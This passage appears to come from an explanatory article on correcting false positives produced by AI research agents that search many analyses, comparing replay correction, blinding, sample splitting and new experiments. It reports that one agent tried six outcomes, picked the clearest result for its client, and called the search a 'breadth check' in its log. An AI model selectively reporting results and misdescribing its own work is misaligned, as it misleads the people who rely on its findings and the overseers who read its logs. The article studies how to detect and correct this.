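In one application, GPT-6-Luna was told that it was working for a pro-immigration group and was given survey data from 46 countries. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). The agent had tried six outcomes and picked the clearest result, though it called the search a "breadth check" in its log. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. That makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value about 0.03, so the result remained significant.

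On the simulated data with no effects, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98.0% to 5.1%. When the data came from three published studies and the treatment was fake, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. Each rate comes from only about 100 datasets, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay picked the original analysis, in which case the method counts the result as not significant. The researchers didn't test the correction on the other three agents in this open-ended setting.

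The correction reduces power, especially when the effect is moderate. When the real effect on employment was 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected it 78.8% of the time and the corrected test 49.5%. When the effect was 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% and 87.9%. Each correction in the power simulations took 240 replays, which would cost about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

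Many agents try to correct for their own searches, but they count only the tests they happened to run. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

### What does replay assume?

The units in the data have to be independent, which excludes time series. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses match. It also has to pick the same analysis reasonably often, but in the open-ended simulations it did so in only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others.

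The agent's tendency to select has to be similar in the subsamples to what it is in the full data, or at least no weaker. That is hard to check, since an effect the agent notices in the full data may not show up in a tenth of them. For the library, a tenth would be 20 borrowers, too few for most analyses an agent might try.

Replay also can't detect selection that happened before the agent started. The method requires a prompt that doesn't depend on the data, so it offers no protection if the library's director noticed a pattern and asked about it. Memory from training causes the same problem. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked its original analysis in about 90% of replays whether or not the result looked good, so λ was 1.00. In 18.7% of replays, its logs included a reference to the economists who had published the data. Disguising the data barely changed λ, so recognition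 probably wasn't the reason for the agent's consistency. But if a model chose an analysis because it remembered a published result, it would do so in every replay, λ would be 1, and replay wouldn't correct the p-value.

### Why run a new experiment?

New data protect against all of these routes. If the library finalizes its analysis code and then runs another trial, it doesn't matter what the designer saw, what the model has memorized or how many tests the agent tried before. Only about one in 20 false findings would be significant again.

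Fa and Culjak argue that researchers should treat an agent's results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They add, following the statistician Ronald Fisher, that one significant experiment is rarely enough. Until then, they want every claim from existing data to come with the agent's best attempts to refute it. Journals could require authors to submit code that runs, and reviewers could use agents to try to refute the main claim.

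Those attacks are useful against confounding and arbitrary choices of method, but much less so against chance, because a pattern that arose by luck in one dataset will survive many reanalyses of it. So I agree with Fa and Culjak that more analysis is no substitute for new measurements.

An experiment still has to be a valid test of the right question, and many claims can't be tested by experiment. Archaeologists can't run an experiment to see whether people used more hatchets in the Bronze Age, so they have to wait for new finds. Laboratory work on a gene can take months. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to remove much of this delay, which would make new experiments a realistic default in some fields.

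These protections can also be combined. The library could show the designer pooled outcomes, freeze the code after testing it on dummy data, and confirm any important result in a second trial. The main options compare as follows:

| Protection | What it hides from the designer | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | All rows and summaries | The schema reveals nothing about the results | Unworkable tests and missed data errors |
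| Pooled outcomes | Who got the treatment | The treatment affects nothing else the designer sees | Works best for randomised trials |
| Masked p-values | Whether each value is p or 1 − p | Independent tests | Needs many hypotheses |
| Hidden signal region | Real data where a signal would appear | Other data and simulations can stand in | Some problems appear late |
| Hidden offset | The size and direction of the effect | The analyst isn't pushing in one direction | Differences between analyses stay visible |
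| Sample splitting | The rows used for the test | Independent rows, and one use of the second part | Less power |
| Reusable holdout | Exact results on the holdout | Independent records and few overfitted questions | A very large dataset |
| Replay correction | Nothing | Independent units and a stable, truthful agent | Hundreds of runs and less power |
| New experiment | Data that don't exist yet | The test answers the right question | Time and money |
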